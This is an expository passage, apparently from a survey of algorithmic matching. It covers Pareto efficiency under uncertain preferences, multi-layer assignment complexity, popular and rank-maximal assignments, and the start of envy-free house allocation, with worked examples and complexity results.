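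The joint probability model can link the agents' preferences. For example, a new bus route might make a distant residence hall more attractive to every student, so one profile could give their rankings with the bus and another their rankings without it. The lottery model cannot express such links, but it is more compact. If 20 agents have two possible rankings each, the lottery model lists 40 rankings, while the joint probability model lists more than a million profiles. An algorithm that goes through the profiles one by one is therefore fast in the joint probability model, where the input lists them all, but not in the lottery model.

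Aziz and colleagues give an example with three agents, of whom only the first is uncertain:

| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c with probability 0.6, b > a > c with probability 0.4 |
| 2 | b > a > c |
| 3 | c > b > a |

If agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c, the assignment is efficient with probability 1. Agents 2 and 3 have their favourites and won't trade, whatever agent 1 prefers. If agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a instead, the assignment is efficient with probability 0.4, because with probability 0.6 agent 1 prefers a and both agents would gain by swapping.

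A certainly efficient assignment is one that is efficient with probability 1. Some instances have no such assignment. Suppose there are two items, a and b, and two agents, each equally likely to prefer either item, independently of the other agent. However the planner assigns the items, there is a 1/4 chance that both agents would prefer to swap, so no assignment is efficient with probability above 3/4.

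The table shows how hard the main questions are in the two models.

| Question | Lottery model | Joint probability model |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a given assignment to be efficient? | #P-complete, but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of uncertain agents | Polynomial |
| Is that probability above 0? | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Is that probability 1? | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Does any assignment have a probability above 0? | Always yes | Always yes |
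| Is any assignment certainly efficient? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Which assignment is most likely to be efficient? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Some assignment always has a probability above 0, because the planner can pick any profile that might occur and run serial dictatorship on it.

### Testing a given assignment

In the joint probability model, we can find the probability that an assignment is efficient by adding up the probabilities of the profiles that have no trading cycles. In the lottery model there may be too many profiles for this, but we can quickly test whether an assignment is certainly efficient. We draw an arrow from each agent to the holder of every item that the agent might prefer to its own. The assignment is certainly efficient if the arrows form no ring, because then no trading cycle can occur. If they do form a ring, there is some chance that all the agents in it want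 to trade, because their rankings are independent.

It is tempting to test whether the probability is above 0 in a similar way, by drawing only the arrows that are certain and looking for a ring. A ring of certain arrows does mean that the assignment is never efficient, but an assignment without one may also never be efficient. In a 2019 version of the paper, written with Péter Biró, Aziz and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 holds b, agent 2 holds a and agent 3 holds c:

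| Agent | Possible rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c or c > b > a |
| 2 | b > a > c or c > a > b |
| 3 | b > c > a |

The only certain arrow goes from agent 3 to agent 1, so there is no certain ring. But some trade is possible whatever the rankings are. If agent 1 prefers c, agents 1 and 3 can swap. If agent 1 prefers a, agents 1 and 2 can swap when agent 2 prefers b, and all three can trade in a ring when agent 2 prefers c.

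A correct test tries to build a picking order by repeatedly finding an agent whose item is the best one left under at least one of that agent's possible rankings, fixing that ranking, and removing the agent and its item. If the test removes everyone, serial dictatorship in this order produces the assignment under the chosen rankings. If it stops before then, every remaining agent prefers some other remaining item to its own under each of its possible rankings, so every profile contains a trading cycle. In the example, the test stops immediately because no agent ever ranks its own item first.

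Calculating the exact probability in the lottery model is much harder. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete even when no agent has more than two possible rankings. They reduce from the problem of counting the ways to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a given list is true, where each clause has the form "x or y".

The reduction creates an agent for each variable and gives each agent an item. With probability 1/2, an agent ranks its own item first, which represents setting its variable to true. Otherwise the variable is false, and the agent ranks its own item just below the items of agents whose variables share a clause with its own. If both variables in a clause are false, their agents want to swap items. If every clause is true, an agent who wants to trade wants only the items of agents who already have their favourites, so no trade is possible. The probability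 that the assignment is efficient is therefore the share of true/false settings that make every clause true. For the clauses "x or y" and "y or z", five of the eight settings work, so the probability is 5/8.

This result concerns the exact probability, which a planner may not need. Drawing 10,000 profiles at random and testing the assignment in each gives an estimate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

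The exact calculation is also manageable when few agents are uncertain. If k agents are uncertain and each has u possible rankings, there are only uᵏ profiles to check. Aziz and colleagues also give a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm, which goes through the uncertain agents one at a time and records only which of their items are connected by chains of possible trades. There are at most 2^(k²) such records, and the running time grows only in proportion to u. The algorithm improves on checking every profile only when agents have very many possible rankings. With five uncertain agents and ten rankings each, there are 100,000 profiles to check directly, while 2^(k²) is more than 33 million.

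### Why certain efficiency is hard to achieve

Deciding whether a certainly efficient assignment exists is NP-complete even with only two profiles. The reduction is from the problem of deciding whether some order of choosing gives item o to agent i, which Saban and Sethuraman proved NP-complete. One profile consists of the original rankings. In the other, agent i ranks o first and every other agent ranks o last, with the rest of each ranking unchanged.

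In the altered profile, i ranks o first and every other agent ranks it last. Every efficient assignment therefore gives o to i, since if another agent held o, both would gain by swapping. A certainly efficient assignment must give o to i and also be efficient under the original rankings. Such an assignment can exist only if some order of choosing gives o to i.

Conversely, suppose some order gives o to i under the original rankings. The same order produces the same assignment in the altered profile. The agents before i took other items while o was still available, so they take the same items when o is at the bottom of their rankings. Agent i then takes o, and the agents after i choose from the same items as before and rank them in the same order. Serial dictatorship therefore produces this assignment in both profiles, so the assignment is efficient in both.

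We can try this with the running example. Suppose the question is whether B can get c:

| Agent | Original profile | Altered profile |
|---|---|---|
| A | a > b > c | a > b > c |
| B | b > a > c | c > b > a |
| C | a > c > b | a > b > c |

If C chooses first, followed by A and then B, C gets a, A gets b and B gets c in both profiles, so this assignment is certainly efficient. But if the question is whether C can get b, every efficient assignment under the altered profile gives b to C. No efficient assignment under the original rankings does that, so no assignment is efficient in both profiles.

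The proof for the lottery model is similar. Each agent may have either its original ranking or its altered one, and any combination across agents may occur. The same order of choosing still produces the same assignment in every combination, since each agent takes the same item under either ranking. The question is therefore NP-complete in the lottery model even when each agent has only two possible rankings.

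Finding the assignment most likely to be efficient is therefore NP-hard, because a planner who had that assignment could quickly test whether its probability of being efficient is 1. Guaranteeing more than half the highest possible probability is also NP-hard. If the two profiles in the reduction are equally likely, every assignment has a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1, so an algorithm with this guarantee would find a certainly efficient assignment whenever one existed. Achieving half is easy with two profiles, since the planner can choose any assignment that is efficient in the likelier profile.

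The 2019 version covers three more models, and deciding whether a certainly efficient assignment exists is NP-complete in all three. In one, each agent reports a ranking with ties, and every way of breaking the ties is equally likely. A tie here means the planner does not know which of the tied items the agent prefers. If agents were instead indifferent between tied items, an efficient assignment would always exist.

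The question becomes easy if the planner is missing only the bottom of each ranking. *Necessarily Optimal One-Sided Matchings* (2020) considers agents who reveal only their top k items, and gives fast algorithms for deciding whether some assignment is efficient however the rankings continue. Suppose there are n agents and n items. If two agents both get items outside their top k, each may prefer the other's, so at least n − 1 agents must get one of their top k. If that is possible, the planner can treat the top-k rankings as incomplete lists and quickly find a largest efficient assignment. If one agent is left over, it takes the last item, which no one else prefers to their own.

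In another of the 2019 models, each agent reports a probability for every pair of items, and its preferences can form a cycle. An agent that represents a committee, for example, may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. With such preferences, every assignment may be inefficient, and Aziz and colleagues show that deciding whether any assignment has a positive probability of being efficient is NP-complete. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026) proves a similar result for agents who can't compare some pairs of items. A change counts as an improvement in this model if someone prefers their new item and nobody prefers their old one. Deciding whether there is an assignment that can't be improved in this way is NP-complete, by a reduction from vertex cover.

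### Ranking items by several criteria

Steindl and Zehavi (2020), in *Parameterized Analysis of Assignment Under Multiple Preferences*, consider agents who rank the items by several criteria. A student might rank rooms by location, rent and size, with no obvious way to combine the three into one ranking. Each criterion gives a layer, which contains one strict but possibly incomplete ranking for every agent. An assignment is α-globally optimal if it is efficient in at least α of the ℓ layers.

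A layer can also represent a possible state of the world, such as traffic conditions that determine which customers a taxi can reach quickly. If the ℓ states are equally likely, an assignment that is efficient in α layers is efficient with probability α/ℓ. Requiring efficiency in every layer then means requiring it with probability 1.

If α is 1, the problem is easy, because any efficient assignment for any one layer solves it. For every fixed α and ℓ with 2 ≤ α ≤ ℓ, it is NP-hard. When α and ℓ are both 2, this follows from the two profiles in the reduction above. For larger α, Steindl and Zehavi add copies of the original profile. For ℓ larger than α, they add layers in which agent i accepts only a new item, different in each layer, and the other agents accept nothing. An assignment that is efficient in one of these added layers is inefficient in all the others, so it cannot be efficient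 in α layers.

The problem remains NP-hard even if no agent lists more than three items in any layer, when there are three layers and the assignment must be efficient in all of them. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is true. For each combination of a clause and a variable, the reduction creates two agents and two items, and which agent holds which item shows whether the variable is true. One layer forces each pair of agents to divide their own two items between them. In another, a trading cycle appears whenever the same variable is true for one clause and false for another. In the third, three agents form a trading cycle if none of the three parts of a clause is true.

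### Trying every order of choosing

Steindl and Zehavi give an algorithm that tries every order of choosing in every layer. For each order, it runs serial dictatorship to produce an assignment, then counts the layers in which that assignment is efficient. The assignment is a solution if the count is at least α. The algorithm always finds a solution if one exists, because every solution is efficient in some layer and some order of choosing produces it there. With n agents and ℓ layers, there are ℓ·n! assignments to test and each test takes polynomial time, so the running time is O*(n!), where the star means that we ignore polynomial factors.

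This is close to the best possible if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves every instance of 3-SAT with v variables in 2^(o(v)) steps, where o(v) is anything that grows more slowly than v. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Steindl and Zehavi prove that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm for this problem runs in O*(2^(o(n log n))) time. For comparison, n! grows roughly like 2^(n log n). The result rules out an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, but one that takes the square root of n! steps could still exist.

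The proof reduces from a problem on a graph whose vertices are the cells of a k × k table. The task is to choose one cell from each row and each column, with an edge between every two chosen cells. Earlier research showed that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm can solve this problem in 2^(o(k log k)) time. The reduction creates an agent for each row, an item for each column and a layer for each cell, and sets α to k.

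In the layer for row i and column j, agent i accepts only item j, and no other agent accepts that item. Another agent r accepts item q only if the graph links the cell in row r and column q to the cell in row i and column j. An assignment that is efficient in this layer must give item j to agent i, and it can give the other agents only items they accept, or nothing. Each agent gets at most one item, so an assignment can be efficient in at most one layer for each row. To be efficient in k layers, it must be efficient in exactly one layer for each row. Every agent then has an item and accepts it in all k of these layers, so the graph must link all k cells to each other. Conversely, any such choice of cells gives an assignment that is efficient in k layers. This assignment uses every item, and it has no trading cycles because the agents in each layer rank the items they accept in the same order.

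The reduction has k agents, k items and α = k, so even when the number of items and α are also small, a much faster algorithm is not possible. But because the reduction has k² layers, it does not rule out a running time of 2 to the power of a constant multiple of n + m + ℓ, where m is the number of items. Steindl and Zehavi left open whether this running time can be achieved.

They also asked which other quantities make the problem manageable when they are small:

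| Small quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents | Fixed-parameter tractable, in O*(n!) time |
| Layers and length of the longest list | NP-hard with three layers and lists of three items |
| Items | Polynomial for any fixed m, but with an exponent that grows with m |
| Items and layers | Fixed-parameter tractable, but with an enormous running time |

When there are few agents, the preference lists can also be shortened. With n agents, serial dictatorship assigns at most n − 1 items before any agent's turn, so no agent gets anything below its nth choice. Each list can therefore stop after n items without affecting the answer.

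Having few items simplifies the problem less than having few agents does, because the planner still has to choose which of many agents receive the items. With three items and 1,000 agents, there are about a billion possible assignments, which a computer can check, but each additional item multiplies that number by about 1,000. Steindl and Zehavi show that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of items, which is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable in that number.

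If there are also few layers, many agents must have identical lists in every layer, and the planner needs to keep at most m + 1 agents of each type. But the number of types grows very fast. With three items and two layers there are already 256 types, so up to 1,024 agents could remain, and trying every order of that many agents is infeasible. For three items, it is much better to check the assignments directly.

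### Checking an assignment under weaker standards

Efficiency in α layers is a demanding standard because there must be α layers in which no group of agents can benefit from trading, and these layers must be the same for every group. *Verification of Multi-Layered Assignment Problems* (Steindl and Zehavi, 2021) defines three weaker standards that allow the layers to differ between groups, and studies how hard it is to check whether a given assignment meets them.

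| Standard | What must hold in at least α layers |
|---|---|
| (k, α)-optimality | For each group of exactly k agents, the group cannot form a trading cycle on its own |
| (k, α)-upper-bounded optimality | The same, for each group of at most k agents |
| (k, α)-subset optimality | For each group of exactly k agents, no trading cycle contains the whole group, even with other agents added |

Some of the definitions also limit the number of layers in which an agent may prefer an unassigned item. The focus is on small groups because large trades are hard to organise. Subset optimality is instead meant for cases where only a large trade would bring enough benefit to justify changing the assignment.

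An assignment can meet the weaker standards even if it is inefficient in every layer. Suppose three agents each hold an item and there are three layers. In one layer only agents 1 and 2 want to swap, in another only agents 2 and 3, and in the last only agents 1 and 3. Each pair is unable to trade in two of the three layers, so the assignment meets all three standards with k = 2 and α = 2.

The weaker standards can also be harder to check. α-global optimality is easy to check by looking in each layer for trading cycles and for unassigned items that some agent prefers to their own. But checking (k, α)-optimality or subset optimality is coNP-hard, even with a single layer and lists of at most three items. When k is the number of agents, checking requires determining whether all the agents can trade in a single cycle. Finding any trading cycle is easy, but finding one that includes every agent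 is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route through a graph can visit every vertex once and return to its start. This problem is NP-hard.

Upper-bounded optimality is easy to check when α = ℓ, because this only requires finding the shortest trading cycle in each layer and seeing whether it has more than k agents. For smaller α, checking it can be coNP-hard, even with only two layers. The reduction adds a layer whose only trading cycle contains every agent, so only the full set of agents could trade in both layers.

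For all three standards, Steindl and Zehavi give algorithms that check an assignment the planner already has, rather than find one. The algorithms take about 2ᵃ steps, ignoring polynomial factors, where a is the number of items assigned. For 20 items, 2ᵃ is about a million. Trying every order of 20 agents would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ runs, although the two running times are for different tasks.

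### Whether real problems are small enough

Steindl and Zehavi argue that some of these quantities are likely to be small in practice, because people usually judge things by only a few criteria and often list only a few options, and a small country such as Israel has few universities and hospitals. But their own results show that few criteria and short lists are not enough to make the problem easy. Having few universities and hospitals also does not necessarily keep the number of items small, because each item in their model goes to at most one agent, so a university with 100 places counts as 100 items.

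Having few agents does help. With 10 agents there are about 3.6 million orders of choosing for each layer, which a computer can easily go through. With 15 there are about 1.3 trillion, which takes a lot of computation, and with 20 the method is infeasible. It could be used to divide rooms among a few flatmates, but not to place the 152 children in Harku's kindergartens.

For larger problems, a planner could extend Biró and Gudmundsson's integer program, which expresses efficiency by giving each item a price. Each layer would have its own prices, but all layers would share the same assignment. Additional layers could make the program much slower to solve. The planner could also run serial dictatorship in many random orders and keep the assignment that is efficient in the most layers. The search can stop if it finds an assignment that is efficient in every layer, but an unsuccessful search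 doesn't prove that none exists.

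## Popular and rank-maximal assignments: choosing by majority or by rank

Most instances have many efficient assignments. A planner who has no scores, such as travel distances, to compare them by needs another way to choose. One option is to let the agents vote between assignments. Another is to give as many agents as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on.

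### Comparing assignments by majority vote

In a vote between two assignments, each agent votes for the one that gives it the item it prefers, and abstains if it likes both items equally. Every agent prefers any item on its list to getting nothing. An assignment is popular if no other assignment beats it in such a vote. Peter Gärdenfors introduced the idea in 1975 for markets in which both sides have preferences.

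Every popular assignment is Pareto optimal, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would win a vote against it. However, some Pareto optimal assignments are not popular. In the running example, giving b to A, c to B and a to C is Pareto optimal, but it loses by two votes to one against giving a to A, b to B and c to C. This second assignment is popular, and so is the one that gives c to A, b to B and a to C.

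Sometimes no assignment is popular. Suppose three agents all rank a > b > c. If the holder of b gets a, the holder of c gets b, and the holder of a gets c, the new assignment wins the vote by two to one, because only the agent who lost a is worse off. The same change wins again from the new assignment, and after three such votes the agents are back where they started. Elections with three or more candidates can produce the same kind of cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox.

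### First choices and fallbacks

Checking directly whether an assignment is popular would mean comparing it with every possible rival. Abraham, Irving and colleagues (2007), in *Popular Matchings*, found a much faster test. An agent's fallback is the best item on its list that nobody ranks first, or nothing if there is no such item. When rankings are strict, an assignment is popular exactly when every item that some agent ranks first is assigned and every agent has either its first choice or its fallback.

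These conditions are sufficient. If a rival assignment makes some agent better off, that agent must currently have its fallback, so its new item is a first-choice item. Another agent already holds that item and must rank it first, because a first-choice item is nobody's fallback, so the current holder loses its favourite. Each agent who gains takes an item from a different agent who loses, so the gainers cannot outnumber the losers.

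Conversely, an assignment that violates the conditions loses a vote against some other assignment. In every such case, some agent i would prefer an item x that is either unassigned or held by an agent j who does not rank it first. If x is unassigned, i can take it. Otherwise, i takes x, j takes its own first choice, and whoever held that item gets nothing. Agents i and j then outvote the one agent who is worse off.

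The test leads to an algorithm, which we can try on an instance from the same paper:

| Agent | Ranking | First choice | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c | a | nothing |
| 2 | a > e > d | a | e |
| 3 | b > a > c | b | nothing |
| 4 | b > c > f | b | f |
| 5 | b > f > d | b | f |
| 6 | c > b > e | c | e |

Each agent has only two options. The algorithm repeatedly finds an item that is an option for just one remaining agent, gives it to that agent and removes both. Only agent 6 can take c. Once agent 6 is removed, only agent 2 can take e, and once agent 2 is removed, only agent 1 can take a. Agent 3 gets nothing, because that is one of its two options and no other agent competes for it. Either of agents 4 and 5 can then take b, and the other takes f.

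This step ends when every remaining item is an option for at least two agents. If fewer items than agents remain, no popular assignment exists. This happens when three agents have identical rankings, because their only options are a and b. Otherwise, the remaining agents and items form rings, and each agent can take the next item in its ring. Finally, if a first-choice item is unassigned, an agent who ranks it first moves up to it.

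The algorithm runs in time proportional to n + L, where n is the total number of agents and items and L is the total length of the lists. The instance above has two other popular assignments, both of which give a to agent 2 and leave agents 1 and 3 with nothing. A planner can find a popular assignment that serves as many agents as any popular assignment can, also in time proportional to n + L.

With ties, a popular assignment must give as many agents as possible one of their first choices. An agent's fallbacks are its best items among those that some assignment meeting this condition can leave over. The algorithm then takes on the order of √n·L steps. A linear-time algorithm would be surprising, because when agents are indifferent among all the items on their lists, finding a popular assignment is the same as finding a largest assignment.

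Abraham and colleagues also tested how often popular assignments exist, using 1,000 random instances for each setting and equal numbers of agents and items. When agents strictly ranked all the items, 556 of the instances with ten agents had a popular assignment, but none of those with 100 agents did. Popular assignments were more common when lists were short. With 100 agents, 519 instances had one when each agent listed four items, but only two did when each listed ten. Ties also made popular assignments more common. When each entry on a full list had an 80 percent chance of being tied with the one before it, 759 of the instances with 100 agents had one.

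### When no assignment is popular

A planner could look for the assignment whose worst defeat is smallest. McCutchen (2008), in *The least-unpopularity-factor and least-unpopularity-margin criteria*, defines two measures of that defeat. The unpopularity margin is the largest number of votes by which any rival wins, and the unpopularity factor is the largest ratio of votes for a rival to votes against it. When three agents rank three items identically, every assignment that uses all three items has a margin of 1 and a factor of 2. The factor is always a whole number unless it is infinite, so if no assignment is popular, every assignment loses to some rival by at least two to one.

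Measuring the margin of a given assignment is easy. We score each pair of agent and item as 1 if the agent prefers the item to its assigned item, −1 if it prefers its assigned item, and 0 if it is indifferent. A rival assignment's total score is its lead in the vote, and the Hungarian method finds the highest total. The given assignment is popular if that total is 0. *On the Equivalence of the Graph-Structural and Optimization-Based Characterizations of Popular Matchings* (2025) proves directly that this test is equivalent to the test based on first choices and fallbacks.

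Finding an assignment with the smallest margin or factor is NP-hard, even with strict rankings. McCutchen proves both results with one reduction from 3-SAT.

*Minimal Envy and Popular Matchings* (2019) proposes an efficiently computable alternative, an assignment that is popular among the largest possible group of agents. If three agents rank items a, b and c identically, an assignment that gives a and b to two of them is popular between those two. But this standard ignores the vote of the third agent, who gets c.

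Lotteries avoid the problem. Kavitha, Mestre and Nasre (2011), in *Popular mixed matchings*, compare two lotteries by the expected number of votes for each, and prove that some lottery never loses such a comparison. This follows from a game in which two players each name an assignment, and the player whose assignment loses the vote pays the other one dollar per vote of the margin. Because the rules treat both players alike, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player can choose an assignment at random in a way that does not lose money on average, whatever the other player does. That random choice is a popular lottery. When three agents rank three items identically, for example, the lottery that gives each agent a 1/3 chance of each item is popular.

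The game has too many possible moves to list, but the expected votes depend only on the probability matrix. Kavitha and colleagues therefore use the matrix's entries as the variables of a linear program, which is like an integer program except that the variables can be fractions. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, and the size of this one grows in proportion to n + L.

Popular lotteries can still leave some agents envious. In another instance from the paper, agents 1 and 2 rank a > b, agents 3 and 4 rank c > d, and agent 5 ranks a > d. One popular lottery always gives d to agent 5. A coin toss decides whether agent 1 or 2 gets a, with the other getting b, and whether agent 3 or 4 gets c, with the other getting nothing. Agent 3 has only a 1/2 chance of getting one of its top two items, while agent 5 is certain to get one of them. The lottery is therefore not SD envy-free,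 and agent 3 will envy agent 5 if it likes d almost as much as c. Sharing each item equally among the agents who want it most seems fairer but is not popular, because that lottery loses to a fixed assignment by an expected 1.5 votes to 1.67.

Extra copies of the items also solve the problem. In *The Popular Dimension of Matchings*, Connor, Langevin and colleagues (2025) consider a planner who offers two assignments at once. Each agent judges the pair by the better of the two items it receives. They prove that there is always a pair that no single assignment beats, even if rankings have ties and votes have different weights. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* gives a simple way to find such a pair when rankings are strict and votes count equally. The planner makes two copies of every item and lets the agents choose in turn. If three agents all rank a first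 and b second, two get a and the third gets b.

The method works because an agent who does better under a rival assignment must get an item whose two copies had both gone to other agents. The rival assignment has only one copy of that item, so both of those agents must move to something else. If either of them also gains, that agent displaces two more. These chains cannot form a loop, because the agents in a loop could have improved the original pair without making anyone worse off. The chains must therefore end with agents who lose, and the losers outnumber the gainers. A university that can double the number of places on its courses could use this result, but it doesn't help with a fixed set of rooms.

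Voting repeatedly until the agents settle on an assignment is a poor alternative. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies instances with at least five agents, as many items as agents, and strict, complete rankings. It shows that a series of votes, in which each new assignment beats or ties with the previous one, can lead from any assignment to any other, with at most two exceptions. This holds unless all the agents have different first choices, or all but two do and those two share a second choice that nobody ranks first. Whoever decides what to vote on next could therefore lead the agents to an assignment that is bad for nearly all of them. The paper also proves that every Pareto optimal assignment beats or ties with at least half of all assignments, so the result of serial dictatorship always does too.

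### When everyone must receive an item

A popular assignment may leave many agents with nothing. One instance from a family given by Kavitha, Mestre and Nasre has ten pairs of agents. In each pair, the first agent ranks x > y and the second ranks y > z. All ten pairs share the same x, but each has its own y and z. The planner could give all 20 agents their second choice. But a popular assignment must give each y to the second agent in the pair, who ranks it first. One of the ten first agents then gets x, and the other nine get nothing. This assignment beats giving everyone their second choice by 11 votes to 9.

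*The popular assignment problem* (Kavitha, Király and colleagues, 2021) therefore restricts the vote to assignments that serve as many agents as possible. In the instance with ten pairs, the winning assignment gives one pair its first choices, x and y, and everyone else their second choice. The restriction can also create a popular assignment where there was none. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a > b and agent 3 ranks a > b > c. A popular assignment in the usual sense would have to give each of the three agents either a or b, so none exists. If everyone must be served, agent 3 has to take c, and the two ways of dividing a and b between agents 1 and 2 tie, so both are popular.

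Their algorithm gives every item a level, starting at 0. In each round, an agent may take its favourite among the highest-level items on its list. It may also take its favourite among the items one level lower, if it prefers that item to all the highest-level ones. The algorithm finds a largest assignment that follows these rules. If this assignment leaves anyone out, the algorithm raises each unassigned item by one level and tries again. In the example with three agents, it needs three rounds:

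| Round | Levels of a, b, c | Options of agents 1 and 2 | Options of agent 3 | Unassigned items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | a | a | b, c |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | a or b | a or b | c |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | a or b | b or c | none |

We can use the levels to prove that the resulting assignment is popular. Under the rules, any item that an agent prefers to its own is at least one level lower, and any item it likes less is at most one level higher. An agent who votes for a rival assignment therefore moves down at least one level, and an agent who votes against it moves up at most one. With equal numbers of agents and items, both assignments use every item, so the total number of levels moved down equals the total moved up, and the votes for the rival cannot outnumber the votes against it.

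If an item reaches level n, where n is now the number of agents, no popular assignment exists. The procedure takes on the order of L·n^2.5 steps, or about a billion for 100 agents who each rank 100 items.

Kavitha and colleagues can decide in polynomial time whether a popular assignment that serves everyone can include certain pairs and exclude others. The same question for efficient assignments is NP-complete, even for a single pair. Popularity is a much stricter condition than efficiency, and the algorithm can use the levels to search for assignments that meet it.

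Finding a popular assignment that serves everyone becomes NP-hard when it must also have the lowest total cost, even if rankings are strict and every pair costs either 0 or 1. It follows that finding one that includes as many pairs as possible from a given list of desired pairs is also NP-hard. If the assignment doesn't have to serve everyone, an algorithm by Kavitha and Nasre, which Mc Dermid and Irving describe, finds a popular assignment with the lowest total cost in polynomial time.

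If no popular assignment serves everyone, the planner may accept one that loses by at most k votes. An extended version of the algorithm takes on the order of L^(k+1)·n^2.5 steps to find such an assignment, if one exists, so raising k by one multiplies the bound by L. The problem is NP-complete when k is part of the input. Kavitha and colleagues give strong evidence that the exponent has to grow with k when rankings have ties.

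The planner can also compromise between popularity and the number of agents served. If an agent's vote counts t times when one assignment gives it an item and the other gives it nothing, then an assignment that wins or ties against every other serves at least t/(t + 1) of the maximum number of agents, or three quarters when t = 3.

### Rank-maximal assignments

An assignment is rank-maximal if it gives as many agents as possible their first choice, then, subject to that, as many as possible their second choice, and so on. In the running example, the only rank-maximal assignment gives a to A, b to B and c to C, for two first choices and one second choice. The other popular assignment, which gives c to A and a to C, ties with it in a vote but has two first choices and one third choice.

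A rank-maximal assignment always exists, and the Hungarian method can find one if the planner scores each first choice higher than n second choices combined, each second choice higher than n third choices combined, and so on. Each agent's preferred items score higher, so the result is Pareto optimal. But with 100 agents and 100 ranks, the largest scores have about 200 digits. *Rank-Maximal Matchings* (Irving, Kavitha and colleagues, 2006) gives an algorithm that avoids such large numbers by adding one rank at a time.

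In the instance with six agents, the algorithm starts with first choices only. At most three agents can get theirs, with a going to agent 1 or 2, b to agent 3, 4 or 5, and c to agent 6. Every such assignment uses a, b and c and includes agent 6, so the algorithm deletes all lower-ranked pairs that involve any of these items or agent 6. The remaining second-choice pairs are agent 2 with e and agent 5 with f. With these pairs added, five agents can get items. Agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets e, agent 5 gets f, agent 6 gets c, and either agent 3 or agent 4 gets b. No third-choice pair survives the next round of deletions, so the algorithm stops.

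In general, each round finds a largest assignment among the remaining pairs, then deletes the pairs that no largest assignment uses. If every largest assignment matches a particular agent or item, the round also deletes the lower-ranked pairs involving that agent or item. The running time is on the order of L times the smaller of n + C and C·√n, where C is the worst rank that any agent receives.

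Only one of the two rank-maximal assignments in this instance is popular. The other gives b to agent 3, f to agent 5 and nothing to agent 4. Agents 4 and 5 prefer an assignment that gives f to agent 4 and b to agent 5, and they outvote agent 3, who loses b. This alternative is popular but not rank-maximal, because f is agent 4's third choice.

Ghosal, Nasre and Nimbhorkar (2014), in *Rank-Maximal Matchings*, prove that counting rank-maximal assignments is #P-complete. But they give fast algorithms for finding every agent-item pair that appears in at least one rank-maximal assignment, and for deciding whether a given rank-maximal assignment is popular among them.

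### Agents with unusual and common tastes

With strict rankings, both criteria favour an agent whose first choice nobody else ranks first. Agent 6, the only agent who ranks c first, gets c in every popular and every rank-maximal assignment. Under serial dictatorship, agent 4 could take c, its second choice, if it chose before agent 6 and b was already taken.

Both criteria can disadvantage agents who want the same items as everyone else. Every item on agent 3's list is someone else's first choice, except b, which agents 4 and 5 also list. Agent 3 gets nothing in all four popular assignments, so drawing one of them at random would not help it. A rank-maximal assignment may give it b, depending on how the planner breaks the tie between agents 3 and 4. Serial dictatorship in random order gives agent 3 at least a 1/6 chance of b, since it may choose first.

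In the instance with ten pairs, every rank-maximal assignment also gives 11 agents their first choice and nine agents nothing. A planner who is more concerned about the agents who do worst can choose a generous assignment, which serves as many agents as possible, then minimizes the number who get the worst rank, then the number who get the next worst, and so on. With the ten pairs, it gives two agents their first choice and the other 18 their second.

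Popularity also ignores how low an agent ranks the item it receives. Suppose ten agents rank ten items, agents 1 and 2 both rank a first, and each of the other eight has a different favourite. One item, j, is then nobody's first choice. Suppose also that agent 2 ranks j second and agent 1 ranks it last. Giving a to agent 2, j to agent 1 and the other eight agents their favourites is still a popular assignment. A rank-maximal assignment gives a to agent 1 and j to agent 2.

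Neither criterion is strategyproof. In the instance with six agents, agent 3 truly ranks a second and gets nothing if it reports honestly. If it ranks a first instead, it competes with agents 1 and 2 for a, and some popular assignments give a to agent 3. Under the rank-maximal criterion, an honest agent 4 could lose b to agent 3 and get nothing, but it can guarantee itself f by ranking f first.

Rules that depend on numerical ranks can be manipulated in another way. McCutchen reports that MIT once assigned new students to residence halls by minimising the sum of the cubes of their ranks. A student could improve their chance of getting their true favourite by listing other sought-after halls just below it, because missing the favourite would then add more to the sum. This does not work when the rule is popularity and the added halls are other students' first choices, since the student's first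 choice and fallback stay the same.

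## Envy-free assignment when there are more items than agents

An efficient, popular or rank-maximal assignment can still leave some agents envying others. If there are more items than agents, the planner may be able to prevent this by leaving the most contested items unused. In the earlier example with two agents and three items, here called a, b and c, agent 1 ranks a > b > c and agent 2 ranks a > c > b. If nobody gets a, agent 1 can have b and agent 2 can have c without envy.

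Every agent must receive exactly one item in this version of the problem, and rankings are enough to tell who is envious.

### The cost of leaving items unused

The assignment in the example is inefficient because it leaves item a unassigned. No assignment here is both envy-free and efficient, because an efficient one must assign item a, and whoever doesn't get it envies the agent who does.

The same conflict arises whenever the agents cannot all have a favourite, because an assignment is both envy-free and efficient only if every agent gets one of its favourites. Suppose an envy-free assignment gives some agent none of its favourites. No other agent can hold one of them, or the first agent would be envious. The favourites are therefore unused, and the agent could take one without making anyone worse off, so the assignment is not efficient.

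Avoiding envy can leave many more agents with items they dislike. *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation* (Madathil, Misra and Sethia, 2024) gives an example with ten agents, nine items that everyone likes and ten that nobody likes. If the planner assigns any of the nine, at least one agent gets an item it dislikes and envies an agent who got one of the nine. The only envy-free solution is to give all ten agents items they dislike, although nine of them could have had one they like.

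### How to find an envy-free assignment

Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an envy-free assignment or shows that none exists:

1. Draw a line from each agent to each of its favourites among the remaining items.
2. Look for a matching along these lines that gives every agent an item. If there is one, it is an envy-free assignment.
3. If not, find a group of agents who have fewer favourites between them than the group has members. Delete all of the group's favourites.
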